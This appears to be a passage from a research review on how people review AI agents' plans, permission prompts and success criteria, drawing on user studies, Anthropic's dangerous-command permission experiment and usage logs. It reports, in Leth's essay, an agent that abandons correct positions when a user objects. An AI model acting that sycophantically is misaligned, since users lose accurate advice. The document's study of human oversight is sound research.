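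The measure has a weakness, because it compares people's trust with the plan's score, not with what the agent went on to do. The credit card plan counted as flawed, but when the agent worked alone it still got the right result 78% of the time, so trusting that plan was reasonable. The plan for the trip to Japan was perfect, but the agent usually picked the wrong itinerary, so people who distrusted the plan were right about the outcome and still counted as miscalibrated.

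The currency task is the clearest case of misplaced trust. The original plan never produced the right result, but more than 80% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it.

### What people changed

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 edited at least one, but few repaired the currency plan. Its average quality rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in one group and 2.4 in the other, as it would if about one person in nine raised it to 5 and the rest left it at 2. Consistent with this, 10% of results were correct when the agent worked alone and 13% when people checked its actions.

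Participants split steps 126 times across the six tasks. That would have been enough for every participant to repair the currency plan, so many of the splits were probably in the wrong place or in plans that didn't need them. Participants deleted steps 394 times, and deleting a step also removed everything listed under it.

Editing lowered the average quality of all three perfect plans and of the TV repair plan, partly because a plan that already scores 5 can only get worse. But in the alarm task, editing also reduced the share of correct results, from 95% to 75% when the agent worked alone and from 89% to 82% when people checked its actions. Chance is unlikely to explain this fall, though it could explain the falls in the other tasks. The true harm may have been slightly greater, because He and colleagues excluded four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans.

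Across all six tasks, the agent working alone got the right result 54% of the time with the original plans and 47% with the edited plans. When people checked each action, the figures were 53% and 56%. Neither difference is reliable, and both depend on the researchers' choice to make half the plans flawed.

People who could edit plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration than people who couldn't. They were less confident in the plans, though they reported trusting them just as much. One participant found planning "really challenging" and mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

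### Checking the actions as well

Even with a good plan, one that scored 5, the agent failed the task about a third of the time, usually because it filled in a detail incorrectly or didn't produce an action that would run.

Checking each action helped with the trip to Japan, where people could overrule the agent's choice of itinerary. Among those who had to accept the plan, it raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%. Most of them still got a wrong result, although the request stated the dates and places the itinerary had to match.

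On the currency task, checking the actions didn't help anyone who had to accept the plan. If they noticed during the work that the agent had skipped the second transaction, they could no longer add a step for it. He et al. therefore recommend letting users change the plan and the actions together.

The agent and its rule of one action per step are out of date, and a current coding agent could probably handle two transactions in one step. The researchers also set the participants' tasks. The flaws concerned how the agent worked, not what the user meant, so the experiment doesn't show how often people notice that an agent has misunderstood them.

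### Questions placed beside a plan

If people trust plans because they look tidy, making them think about the steps might help. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this at Microsoft Research using cognitive forcing functions, which are interruptions that require a person to think before continuing.

In the main experiment, 214 people completed five writing tasks with an AI tool that showed them a plan and a finished draft. For three of the tasks, the researchers put one fault in the plan and made sure the draft had the same fault. In one of these tasks, the user needs a report on reviews of an app, many of which complain about syncing and reminders. The plan's fifth step is to "emphasize commonly cited positives and prioritize general usability improvements", and the draft describes a "largely positive user experience".

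In another task, the user asks for a council meeting summary with action items, but the plan has no step for them. The third faulty plan, for a news summary, contains irrelevant steps.

Everyone first rated how ready the plan and draft were to use. What came next depended on the group:

- **No questions (60 people):** They clicked a "Proceed" button.
- **Assumptions (45 people):** They chose at least one step of the plan and answered a question about it. For the faulty step in the app task, the question began, "What assumptions underlie plan step 5". They could tick "Highlighting positives maintains team confidence and that is most important", tick "Presenting a balanced view of positives and negatives is more persuasive", or write their own answer.
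- **What if (50 people):** They answered "Which is the most critical step in the plan?" and then "What happens if this step fails or changes?"
- **Both (59 people):** They answered the assumption questions and then the "what if" questions.

Everyone then rated the plan and draft again and wrote feedback on them. Ghosh and colleagues counted accepting a faulty plan or draft as overreliance and rejecting a sound one as underreliance.

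### What the questions achieved

The assumptions group had the lowest rates of both overreliance and underreliance. The "what if" group had the highest rate of overreliance, and the difference between these two groups was statistically significant. The reported effect size suggests that this gap was at most about 20 percentage points. Underreliance was highest among people who saw no questions, but no differences in underreliance were significant.

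Ghosh and colleagues conclude that asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. It did rank best, but a product designer would first want to know whether asking questions works better than asking none. Overreliance in the assumptions group did not differ significantly from that in the group without questions.

The paper's appendix makes the result harder to interpret because its estimates reverse the order of the groups in the main results. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, it estimates that the assumptions group judged the plans and drafts correctly 33% of the time, compared with 42% for the group given both sets of questions, 52% for the group given no questions and 58% for the "what if" group.

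The appendix probably shows the rate of wrong judgements by mistake, since its figures also make the faulty plans look easier to judge than the sound ones, again the reverse of the main results. If so, the correct rates would be 67% for the assumptions group and 48% for the group with no questions, a large benefit. But this difference was significant in only one of the appendix's two tests. The assumption questions look promising, but another experiment would have to confirm that they work.

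The questions seemed to add little cognitive load, since the four groups reported similar levels overall. The measure covered mental demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people thought they had done. People found the assumption questions less demanding than both sets of questions together.

Ghosh and colleagues report that users found the "what if" questions more helpful than the questions about assumptions, but the difference in ratings between the two groups was not significant. Users gave the highest ratings to the two sets together, although the combination did not reliably reduce overreliance. In interviews with 12 people who had tried each set separately, six preferred the assumption questions, four preferred the "what if" questions and one preferred no questions. Asking users which questions help them is therefore a poor way to find out which ones help them notice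 faults.

### Why asking about assumptions might work

In one interview, a participant skimmed the draft about the app and didn't know how to start checking it. After the assumption question, they returned to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI had assumed it had information that wasn't in the reviews. Other participants found the "what if" questions harder, and one described them as "more mental work than I expected".

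The assumption questions may also have worked because they contained hints. For the faulty step in the app task, one option mentions "a balanced view of positives and negatives", which the plan lacks. The "what if" group got no such hint. GPT-4o wrote the options, and in a real product the model that made the mistake might have to write the question that exposes it. A question about a particular step is of limited use when the fault is a missing step, as with the council's action items.

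The experiment differed from ordinary plan approval in two ways. First, people could see the finished draft. Of the 12 people interviewed, four began with the plan, five concentrated on the draft, and three looked at the plan only when they needed it. A user who approves a plan before work begins has no draft, so they might read the plan more closely, but they would miss faults that become obvious only in the finished text.

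Second, even the people who saw no questions had to rate the work twice and write feedback, with a possible bonus for good feedback. Most users who approve a plan do much less. A good question would help them more, but they might also answer it without thinking.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic tested how carefully people read permission prompts. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

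Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and testers caught only six that it missed.

The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that people stop reading prompts after approving many of them, since they don't forget during a session which commands are dangerous. If the timing of the dangerous prompt wasn't random, part of the fall could instead be because the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who approved everything quickly from the start.

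About five in six testers approved the command even early in a session, so repetition can't explain those approvals. Some testers may not have recognised the danger, and others may not have cared because the code wasn't theirs.

These figures are weak evidence of how well people review plans. A knowledgeable reader can see the danger in a command, whereas a plan's worst fault may be something it leaves out. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts.

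It is probably a coincidence that people objected to about 13% of the flawed plans in the experiment by He and colleagues and refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands here. The plan reviewers objected to perfect plans just as often as to flawed ones, but the testers refused the dangerous command more than four times as often as ordinary users refuse prompts in general, so a few of the testers were probably reading the prompts.

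Anthropic published the result in its announcement that auto mode would become the default, and the case for that change is stronger if people are bad at reviewing prompts. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands or report how often the classifier blocked harmless ones in the experiment. The second omission matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones. The drop during long sessions is easier to believe than the exact size of the classifier's advantage, because people tend to pay less attention to requests they see dozens of times a day.

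### When people don't look

The testers' falling refusal rate is the clearest sign in these experiments that people approve things without examining them. Asking for fewer approvals should help, because each one is then less routine. But the refusal rate was only 17% early in a session, so fewer prompts alone would not make people good reviewers. If a classifier handles the prompts, people no longer need to read them, but this does not make them examine a plan.

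A question about assumptions makes the user look at the plan, or at least one step of it. In the Microsoft Research experiment, people on average answered questions about more than one step, although they had to answer only one. But they saw only five plans in about an hour, and nobody knows whether the questions would still work on the fiftieth.

Adding more questions doesn't seem to help. People who answered both sets did no better than those who answered only the assumption questions, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the second set may have divided their attention too much.

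### When people look but can't tell

The currency plan shows a different problem. Most people who could edit plans did so, but few saw that one step contained two transactions or realised why that mattered. They had learned the rule only minutes earlier, and the plan reads well in plain English, so reading it more slowly might not have helped.

An assumption question could have helped if one of the options had been "The agent can make two transactions in one step", but whoever wrote the options would have had to know that this was false. Similarly, in the sign-up example, they would have had to know that screen readers can't operate the sliders.

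He and colleagues propose showing each step of the plan alongside the action the agent would take for it. In the currency task, the user would see a purchase of euros and no sale of dollars, which is much easier to notice than a fault in the numbering. They also propose, based on a participant's idea, that the agent first simulate the whole task so that the user can judge the plan by its results. They tested neither idea.

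A trial run should suit tasks whose results are easy to see, such as a travel booking. It would help less with the sign-up page, because a sighted user could look at a working preview without knowing that the sliders were a problem. Someone would have to try the page with a screen reader to find out.

### When people make a good plan worse

In the alarm task, the people who did the most harm were trying to help. Any remedy that makes users more suspicious could lead to more of these well-meant but harmful edits. The assumptions group had the lowest rate of underreliance, which suggests that the questions didn't make people reject sound work. But those participants only wrote feedback, so they couldn't break a plan by changing it.

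Participants who edited plans asked for an "undo" button, which would help people reverse mistakes they notice. The agent also needs to check their edits for mistakes they miss. In the experiment, the agent carried out the edited plan even if the plan no longer matched the request.

A safer design might have users say what is wrong and let the agent rewrite the plan, as Claude Code already allows. The agent could also compare an edited plan with the original request and ask about anything missing, such as "You've deleted the step that cancels Thursday's morning alarm. Do you want to keep that alarm?" The user could answer easily without knowing how the agent turns steps into actions. None of these experiments tested such a check, so it's unclear how many of the spoiled plans it would have saved.

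## What usage records of deployed agents show

In most experiments on plan review, the researchers choose the tasks and know which plans are faulty. Usage records are logs of what people and agents do in a product. They cover people working on their own projects, but nobody has marked the plans in them as sound or faulty.

### Rejected plans and rejected prompts

The rejection rates mentioned earlier, 39% for plans and 3% for permission prompts, come from Anthropic's August 2026 announcement that auto mode would become Claude Code's default. Anthropic concedes that most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a low rejection rate suggests many users are "clicking through reflexively".

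That may be true, but a rejection rate depends on how many proposals are faulty as well as on how carefully people look. Let *f* again be the share of proposals that are flawed and *d* the share of those that the user catches, and let *e* now be the share of sound proposals that the user rejects. Then

rejection rate = *f* × *d* + (1 − *f*) × *e*

Suppose a user rejects 80% of faulty proposals and 2% of sound ones, whether they are plans or prompts. If 47% of plans and 1% of prompts are faulty, this user rejects about 39% of plans and 3% of prompts, despite reading both with equal care. A user who rejected 39% of plans at random, without reading them, would have the same rejection rate for plans.

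Plans probably give users more to object to. If a plan contains ten choices, and each has a 95% chance of suiting the user, there is a 40% chance that at least one won't. A mistaken plan can also waste an hour, so users have more reason to read a plan than a request to run one test.

Users also see plans less often, so they have less chance to form a habit of approving them. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who log their work publicly, and about 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. The agents took 2 million actions but presented a plan through Claude Code's approval step only 2,966 times, so at most about a quarter of the Claude Code sessions included that step.

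Finally, a user may reject a plan just to get a better version. Anthropic's announcement doesn't say whether sending Claude back to keep planning counts as a rejection. If it does, users who start 100 jobs, send plans back 64 times in total and accept every final version will have rejected 39% of the 164 plans they saw.

The SWE-chat logs allow a rough independent check of Anthropic's figure. Presenting a plan made up only 0.1% of all actions, but it was the agent's last action in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. If users interrupted 4.5% of turns, between 1,000 and 1,500 interruptions came just after the agent presented a plan, depending on whether the calculation includes other agents' sessions. That is a third to a half of all plans presented, which is close to Anthropic's figure.

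### Careful review or ordinary iteration

The messages users write when they reject a plan would help to separate the explanations. "You've removed the email confirmation, and we need real addresses" shows that the user found a fault in the plan. "Make the button green too" only adds a request, and "let's work on loading speed instead" only changes the goal.

If users review plans carefully, they should reject flawed plans much more often than sound ones. To test this, researchers need someone other than the user to grade the plans or plant faults in them. In a study by He and colleagues that did grade the plans, participants who couldn't edit them objected to about 13% of both the flawed and the perfect ones. Claude Code's users reject plans three times as often, perhaps because the projects are their own, but that rate doesn't measure whether they reject the flawed ones.

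The time a user takes to approve a plan would help show whether they read it, but only in extreme cases. Someone who approves a two-page plan after three seconds hasn't read it, but a ten-minute delay could mean that they read it closely or that they were away from the computer.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users approve commands without checking them. If 97% of commands are harmless, a user who checks each one carefully will still approve 97% of them. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate, because most of the testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

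Users' settings also affect the approval rate, because prompts that never appear aren't counted. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed permissions or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. Those users may be careless, or may have learned that the prompts they see are nearly always harmless. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, gives an earlier approval rate of 93%. The rise to 97% could reflect a change in who still sees prompts.

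### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers how often Claude Code stops to ask questions and how often users interrupt it. According to a summary of the study by the software company Cosmic, *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, and users interrupted it in 7.1%. A turn runs from a user's message to the agent's next stop. If the chance of a question were the same in every turn, a four-turn session would have about an even chance of including one.

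Claude asked clarifying questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. It also warns that plan mode may affect the results. If people turn on plan mode for difficult jobs, and plan mode makes Claude ask questions, Claude will ask more on those jobs whether or not it is less certain.

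The reasons for stopping were more varied than a lack of clarity in the request:

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

If vague requests caused the same share of stops on the most complex goals, Claude asked about them in about 2% of turns. A choice between approaches may also reveal a misunderstanding, but it's often about how to do the work after both sides have agreed on the goal. These stops could come at any point in a session, so the figures don't show how often Claude asks before it starts work.

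People interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). They also interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because they had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves (14%). Only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements.

Anthropic stresses that Claude stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. In the SWE-chat logs, however, Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0–3.2% of turns and users interrupted in 3.5–5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Baumann and colleagues call the difference from Anthropic's results surprising.

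The rates may differ partly because the studies count questions differently. Baumann and colleagues appear to count uses of a special tool for asking questions, whereas Anthropic had Claude judge why each turn ended. A message that ends "Which would you prefer?" might count as a question only under Anthropic's method. The 16.4% also covers only the most complex goals, while the SWE-chat rates cover all kinds of work. Agents in SWE-chat asked in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written, but in 2.7% when the user wanted an explanation or tests.

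### Corrections after the work

In the SWE-chat logs, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. Baumann and colleagues suggest that agents are gaining autonomy faster than they are learning when to ask for guidance, which leaves users to correct them afterwards.

The 46% doesn't show how many corrections a question would have prevented. Asking what "improve" means could prevent a misunderstanding, but it wouldn't prevent a programming error. It might not prevent a change of mind either, and Baumann and colleagues count changes of mind as corrections, along with misunderstandings.

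The figure is uncertain because a small language model labelled the messages. Its labels for whether a user was pushing back matched human labels on 79 of 100 examples. The logs also omit some failed sessions, since the logging tool doesn't publish a session if the user abandons all the agent's work. 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool.

### Changes with experience

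In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. That share rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. People with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but interruptions could rise without anyone paying more attention. A new user who dislikes an action can refuse it when the agent asks for approval, but an experienced user who has turned those prompts off has to interrupt, so the same objection counts as an interruption instead of a refusal.

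Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users from the start. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* adds that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to interrupt them.

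These approval habits date from before Anthropic made auto mode the default. A new user who now lets Claude run without approval prompts may never have changed the setting.

### Who makes the planning decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the important decisions in each session and credited each one to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

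This suggests that users usually keep control of the goal, including any success criteria. But the 70% depends on whether a decision is counted as the user's when Claude proposes an approach and the user agrees. If it is, a session in which the user approves every plan unread would look like one in which the user did the planning.

Claude took about 16 actions after each message when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about 8 when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions. A misunderstanding can therefore affect more actions before the user's next message in the sessions where users have decided least about the goal.

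The study also relates success to expertise in the task, which need not include programming skill. An accountant who has never used Python can be an expert if they know exactly which rules a script must enforce. Sessions with users rated as novices reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for those rated intermediate or above. When something went wrong, novices gave up with no code written in 19% of sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

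Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work and estimated value, but its ratings of expertise and verified success still overlap. The expertise rating takes account of what users ask Claude to verify, and verified success requires evidence such as passing tests or committed code. A user who asks for tests can therefore raise both ratings, even if the finished work is no better. The overlap can't easily explain the whole link between expertise and success, because novices also did worse on a looser measure. They achieved at least partial success in 77% of sessions, compared with 91–92% for intermediate and more expert users.

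If expertise does improve results, one reason may be that experts can say in advance what a correct result looks like. The study doesn't test this ability separately from experts' other knowledge.

### Planning among Cursor users

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied tens of thousands of Cursor users in 2025. Schulz (2025) summarises the results for Cursor in *The productivity impact of coding agents*. More experienced developers were more likely to plan before generating code, and they accepted more of the agent's work. A one-standard-deviation increase in years of experience was associated with an acceptance rate about 6% higher, for example 53% instead of 50%.

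The same increase in experience made developers 1.6 percentage points more likely to send planning messages first, according to *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, the RDEL newsletter's account of the study. People who planned first also accepted more of the agent's code overall.

Planning may have led to better code, but Schulz suggests other reasons why experienced developers accept more code, including that they choose better-defined tasks and feel more confident judging the result. If developers who plan also give the agent easier tasks, they would accept more of its code even if the plans had no effect. The study counted requests to plan, not approvals, so it doesn't show whether anyone found a fault in a plan.

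Sarkar works outside Cursor, but the data comes from Cursor's product. SWE-chat is more independent because its logs come from developers' public projects.

### The missing record for deep research

No company appears to have published how often deep-research users answer clarifying questions, edit the proposed plan or accept it unchanged. The closest public data is on Asta, a set of AI tools for scientific research. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that 50.5% of people who used Asta's question-answering tool went back to an earlier report, and 18.8% submitted a duplicate query.

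One user commented that a result was very good but needed "a historical component". The user might have asked for this before the search if shown a plan, or might have thought of it only after reading the report. Data on how often users answer questions and edit plans wouldn't show which is true, but it would show whether people use the steps that OpenAI, Google and Alibaba have built.

### What the logs leave out

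Usage records can show a task as successful even when the result later causes problems. Suppose a user approves the plan to put sliders on the sign-up page, the tests pass, and the user commits the code and thanks Claude. The log contains an approved plan and strong evidence of success. A month later, people who use screen readers email complaints, which no usage study covers. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't observe such real-world outcomes.

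Logs also don't show whether a question was necessary. If Claude asks which of two approaches to use and the user picks the one Claude would have chosen anyway, the question still counts as a request for clarification. When Claude guesses correctly without asking, the log may look the same as one in which the request was clear.

Language models make many of the judgements in these studies, and privacy rules prevent Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying conversations to check them. Anthropic has compared some labels with automatic records, and more than 90% of sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. Labels for whether a request was vague or who made a decision are much harder to check. In February 2026, Anthropic began a pilot in which outside groups, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, could submit their own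 questions about its usage data, though Claude still read the conversations and answered the questions.

Comparing sessions with and without a step such as manual approval doesn't show what the step achieved, because users choose when to use it. Anthropic's August announcement gives figures for sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which users manually answered permission prompts, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People may have used manual approval for riskier work, which could explain the higher rate.

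A comparison of planned and unplanned work would have the same problem. If people plan their hardest jobs, planning could look harmful even if it helped. Randomly assigning the plan step, as in the trial design suggested earlier for questions, would avoid this, but no company that sells these agents appears to have published such a test.

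## Interviews and practitioners' reports on settling plans and criteria in advance

When an agent asks a user to approve success criteria before work begins, the user may not yet know what a good result would look like. Librarians faced the same difficulty because people often asked them for something other than what they needed. For *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, Taylor (1968) interviewed librarians and information specialists about how they dealt with this.

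Taylor describes four stages that a question goes through. A person first feels a vague dissatisfaction that they probably couldn't put into words (the visceral need). They then form a rambling idea of the problem (the conscious need) and later a clear statement of it (the formalized need). Finally, they reword the question to fit what they think the library can supply (the compromised need). The librarian usually hears only this last version and has to work back towards the earlier ones.

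A user who tells a coding agent to "cut the sign-up form to three fields" may have done the same rewording, turning a worry about many complaints into a task an agent can do. If the agent asks only which three fields to keep, it won't learn about the complaints.

Taylor's librarians also asked why the person wanted the information and what kind of answer they would accept. Sometimes they paused to do a brief search, then asked whether the results were close to what the person wanted. Taylor chose specialist libraries partly because their users were motivated and had some idea of what they would accept. Someone who uses a research agent to explore an unfamiliar subject may find it even harder than those users did to say what they want.

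The information scientist Nicholas Belkin and his colleagues later went further, arguing that people cannot, in principle, specify their information needs precisely, because they would have to describe what they don't know. Belkin's group therefore wanted search systems to ask people about their problem instead. By the same reasoning, an agent may learn more by asking "What made you ask for this?" than "What are your success criteria?"

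### Criteria that changed during grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" to describe how people in its study changed their standards as they judged a model's work. Nine practitioners who had built products on language models each spent up to 40 minutes with a tool called EvalGen. Most used it to write automatic checks for a program that picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets.

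EvalGen has a language model suggest criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to. It then generates several possible checks for each criterion, either as code or as instructions to another model. Meanwhile, the user marks some of the program's outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

Eight of the nine participants were pleased that the suggested criteria matched what they wanted. Yet five of those eight changed or wanted to change their criteria as they graded more outputs. They thought of new criteria when they saw kinds of mistakes they hadn't expected, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two people had required every item the program extracted to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough if most were.

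Participants could agree on a criterion's wording but interpret it differently. All of them wanted no hashtags in the output. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the program to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check for the "#" character, which suited only the second participant. The first refined the criterion only after grading several outputs.

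Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would lead people to settle on fixed criteria, because participants adapted their standards to what the model produced. The sessions were too short to test this. Participants also judged many outputs from a program meant to run repeatedly, which gave them more chances to change their minds than someone who orders a single report would have. But that person may not discover a problem with the criteria until all the work is finished.

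Changing a criterion doesn't necessarily improve it. The two people who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. People also risk sticking to an old standard for its own sake. One participant said twice that they had marked an output as bad only to be consistent with their earlier marks.

### Approving criteria, then reading a draft

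Suppose the manager of a small charity asks a research agent to compare project-planning tools. The agent proposes these criteria, and the manager approves them:

> 1. The report covers ten tools.
> 2. It gives a price, with a source, for each tool.
> 3. It fits on two pages.

The draft meets all three. But the manager finds it hard to choose among ten tools, and then notices that some of the prices are per user. One tool costs £8 a month per user, and another costs £150 a month for any number of users. The charity has 25 volunteers, so the first tool would cost £200 a month, more than the second.

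The manager revises the criteria:

> 1. The report covers the three tools that volunteers could most easily use without training.
> 2. It gives each tool's total monthly price for 25 people, with a source.
> 3. It fits on two pages.

The agent could have prevented the change to the second criterion by asking how many people would use the tool, since the manager knew that from the start. But the first criterion changed because the manager, who had thought ten tools sounded thorough, discovered only by trying to use the long list that a shorter one would be more useful.

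If the agent needed 4 minutes to research each tool, it could have shown the manager a partial draft covering two tools after 8 minutes, instead of the whole report after 40. The manager would probably have noticed the problem with the prices, but two entries wouldn't have shown that ten were too many.

### The case for agreeing early

Software engineers have long disagreed about whether to specify a program fully before building it or to build a rough version and learn from people's reactions. *Prototyping Versus Specifying* (Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt, 1984) compared the two approaches by having seven teams build the same small program, four starting with written specifications and three with prototypes.

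The prototyping teams' programs performed about as well as the specifying teams' but contained about 40% less code and took 45% less effort. They were easier to learn and use but somewhat less robust and somewhat weaker in functionality. The specifying teams produced more coherent designs and software that was easier to integrate.

With only three or four teams on each side, a few unusually good programmers could have shifted the averages. Agents have made rough versions much easier to build than they were in 1984, which strengthens the case for prototypes. But a written specification may still be worthwhile if several people or agents have to build parts that fit together.

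Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, hypothesize that planning with the user first also makes late corrections less likely and lets users add what they know about how to do the task. In their example, a user asks an agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop, and the agent plans to look on Amazon. The request is clear, but the user may know that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger.

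Writing down criteria early also records what the user originally wanted. Suppose the charity manager had required every tool to work offline, and only two did. The manager might drop the requirement because it turned out not to matter, or because the draft made it inconvenient. Without a written record, nobody would later ask which reason was the real one.

### Tools for planning together

Magentic-UI is a research prototype from Microsoft that can browse the web, run code and handle files. If a request seems unclear, the agent asks a question. It then shows a plan, which the user can edit directly or through chat, and waits for the user to accept it. The user can also pause the work or take over the agent's browser.

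Mozannar and colleagues first tested the agent on GAIA, a set of difficult questions. It answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with help from a simulated user that had a human-written solution plan. However, in 18% of the tasks, the agent gave no final answer and the simulated user supplied one. If most of those answers were right, they account for most of the 21.6-point gain, and help with planning accounts for little.

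In one-hour interview sessions, 12 participants had an AI agent order a pizza, collect tuna recipes and compare aquarium ticket prices, all at the same time. Seven edited plans before the agent began work, usually to add personal preferences. Ten changed the plan while the agent was working, with mixed success.

Five participants wanted the agent to ask more questions about vague requests. One, who had asked for restaurant recommendations, wanted it to ask about their budget and whether they were vegan. But three found it excessive to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves. The second approval does let the user check that the agent understood the change.

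Some participants were easy to satisfy. One said they were "generally quite lenient on the plans" because they were new to the tool and didn't understand it well. Another noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website but decided to trust it anyway. Five complained that the plans were wordy or packed several ideas into one step, which would make a fault easier to miss. Mozannar and colleagues didn't measure whether planning together saved time.

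*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for researchers that lets planning continue throughout the work. The agent writes a plan inside the user's document, and the user can assign each step to the agent or to themselves. The user can then run one step, correct its result, and change the remaining steps before going on.

Sixteen researchers tried both Cocoa and a chat-based agent, for about 25 minutes each. They gave Cocoa a median of 4 out of 5 for how easily they could steer it, compared with 3 for the chat version, and nobody rated Cocoa lower. Ratings for ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly, though a study of 16 people could have missed a moderate difference.

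Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps in their plans, often because of something they had seen in the results. One repeated a search for papers to include their preferred publications, then changed later parts of the plan. Several ran the steps one at a time so that an early mistake wouldn't spoil later steps. Two preferred to let the agent keep running while they read, knowing they could go back.

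Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects, and kept more steps for themselves than they had in the lab. One often did the last step personally because it concerned the project's main new idea. If users approve a plan only once, before any results exist, they have no natural point at which to make changes like these.

### Decisions that a finished plan hides

Developers who use coding agents every day disagree about whether a plan helps them see what the agent has decided. In *The model will hand you a confident plan for anything*, Leth (2026) says that most of the value he gets from Claude Code comes from the plan. But he says he can't tell which parts of a finished plan deserve attention, because it describes careful choices and arbitrary defaults in the same confident tone.

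In one case, Claude Code proposed storing an app's list of categories in the app's settings. Leth asked what would happen if someone used two devices. The settings didn't sync, so the categories wouldn't have either, and he had the agent move them into the app's main data. He knew to ask because he had built apps that sync. A user without that experience could have read the plan carefully and still approved it.

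Leth also finds that the agent tends to give in when he objects, even if it was right. It then explains why his idea is better, though he has offered no new argument. Such an agent would do little to prevent the harmful edits that people made to good plans in the experiment by He and colleagues. Leth's remedy is a rule that the agent must not change its position just because he disagrees, and must say why if it does.

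*Unsupervised Work*, a 2026 essay by the developer of a coding agent called Acolyte, is more critical of plan approval. The developer argues that people skim a long plan, approve it, and then feel committed to it. When the finished code looks wrong, they wonder whether they agreed to it, so they are slower to object than if they had never seen a plan. That effect is plausible, but the essay doesn't test it. Its claim that every developer skims plans is also stronger than the usage records support.

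The essay proposes building the plan in conversation, one or two steps at a time, as two colleagues might at a whiteboard. This would make each decision easier to notice but take more of the user's time. If the agent discusses a 15-step plan two steps at a time, the user has to respond about eight times instead of once.

### Complexity, and better models

In *Plan Mode Is A Trap*, Kellogg (2026) argues that planning makes software too complicated. He asked 10 to 15 job candidates to each build a small web app with any AI tools they liked. The more time they spent planning, the longer and more complex the rest of the work became. He describes the correlation as almost perfect but gives no figures.

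Kellogg suspects that the user and the model encourage each other to add impressive technology, since the user no longer has to do the extra work. He admits he may be wrong. Candidates with more ambitious ideas may have needed more planning, and people in a job interview have a reason to show off. He advises describing the situation to the agent, including who will use the app, how reliable it must be and what tends to break, before discussing technology. Like Belkin's advice, this puts the problem before the solution.

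*Plan mode is dead* (Nadeem, 2026), the post that caused the argument on Hacker News, draws on the failure of Nuanced, a coding app Nadeem had built. Users answered questions, reviewed a long specification and approved it before the agent began. Early users had little interest in reading the specification. The team added a guided tour of its important parts, but this only gave users more to read.

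Nadeem now distinguishes two purposes of planning. The first is to give the model precise enough instructions, which matters less as models get better at exploring a project and making reasonable assumptions. The second is to help people understand what they are building, which Nadeem thinks matters more than ever, especially when someone runs several agents at once. Nuanced did the second badly because it made people finish thinking before they had seen anything work.

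The first part of this argument holds for facts a model can find in the code but is weaker for facts only the user knows, such as who the sign-up page is for.

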